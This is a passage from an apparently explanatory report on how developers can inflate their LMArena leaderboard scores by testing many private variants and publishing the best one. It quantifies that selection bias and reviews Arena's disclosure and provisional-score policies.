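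LMArena points out that the identical copies' intervals overlap. With intervals of about ±21 points, the scores of two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The overlap does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from such chance gaps.

Messing's estimates help reconcile the two sides. With a median of 163 votes per model, publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points. With a median of 3,464 votes, as at launch, it would add about 10, close to LMArena's figure. Even 10 points can change the order at the top, where four points separated the first two models in November 2026. If one judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain could still be 41 points at the larger sample size, because more battles do not remove the noise from the choice of judge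 and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompt wordings would reduce the gain to 7 points.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy, while LMArena replies that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy from that date, written by the group behind the site (LMSYS, 2024), limited the leaderboard to publicly available models. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was not explicit. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release.

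Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the version dated 30 April 2026, states that all developers may test multiple variants, subject to capacity. If a model has anonymous pre-release votes, its score is labeled "preliminary" until it receives "enough fresh votes", a threshold the document does not quantify. Arena keeps these rules in its later policy. If the earlier votes stay in the calculation, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total, so adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 6.6 points.

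Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every result, but Arena's policy includes neither. Developers still receive results privately and may withdraw a variant during testing, so leaderboard readers cannot tell how many attempts preceded a published score.
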